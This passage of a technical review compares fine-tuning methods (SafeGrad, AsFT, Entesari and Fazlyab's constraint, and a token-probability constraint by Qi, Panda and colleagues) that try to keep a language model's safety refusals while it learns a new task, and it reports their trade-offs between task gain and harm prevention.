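Two methods in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison constrain the model's behavior on safety examples instead of restricting how its weights can change. One of them, SafeGrad, compares the task gradient with a second gradient that keeps the model's outputs close to the aligned model's, as measured by KL divergence. When the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad removes the conflicting part of the task gradient.

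Entesari and Fazlyab's method aims to let the loss rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of safety examples. They argue that limiting the average rise isn't enough, because an average of 0.1 could mean that the loss stayed the same on 95 of 100 examples and rose by 2 on the other five, making those five safe answers about seven times less likely. Training follows the ordinary gradient unless the next step would risk exceeding the 5% limit, in which case the method makes the smallest correction that prevents this.

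Holding these outputs steady preserves refusal almost by definition, so the more useful test is how much the model can still learn. With 5% harmful data, SafeGrad prevented 46% of the rise in harmfulness and kept 92% of the gain in maths. Entesari and Fazlyab's method prevented 70% of the rise but kept only 45% of the gain. With SafeGrad, the model could therefore learn most of the task with less damage to safety, though neither method achieved both full learning and full protection.

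These results favor measuring change in outputs on harmful requests over measuring total distance in weights. The model learned far more with SafeGrad than with AsFT, although AsFT protected it better. The evidence from harmless data is stronger. Qi, Panda and colleagues preserved most of Llama 2's refusals, with little loss in task performance, by constraining changes in token probabilities. They applied this constraint to the task's answers and used no safety examples, so the model could not have kept its refusals by practicing them.
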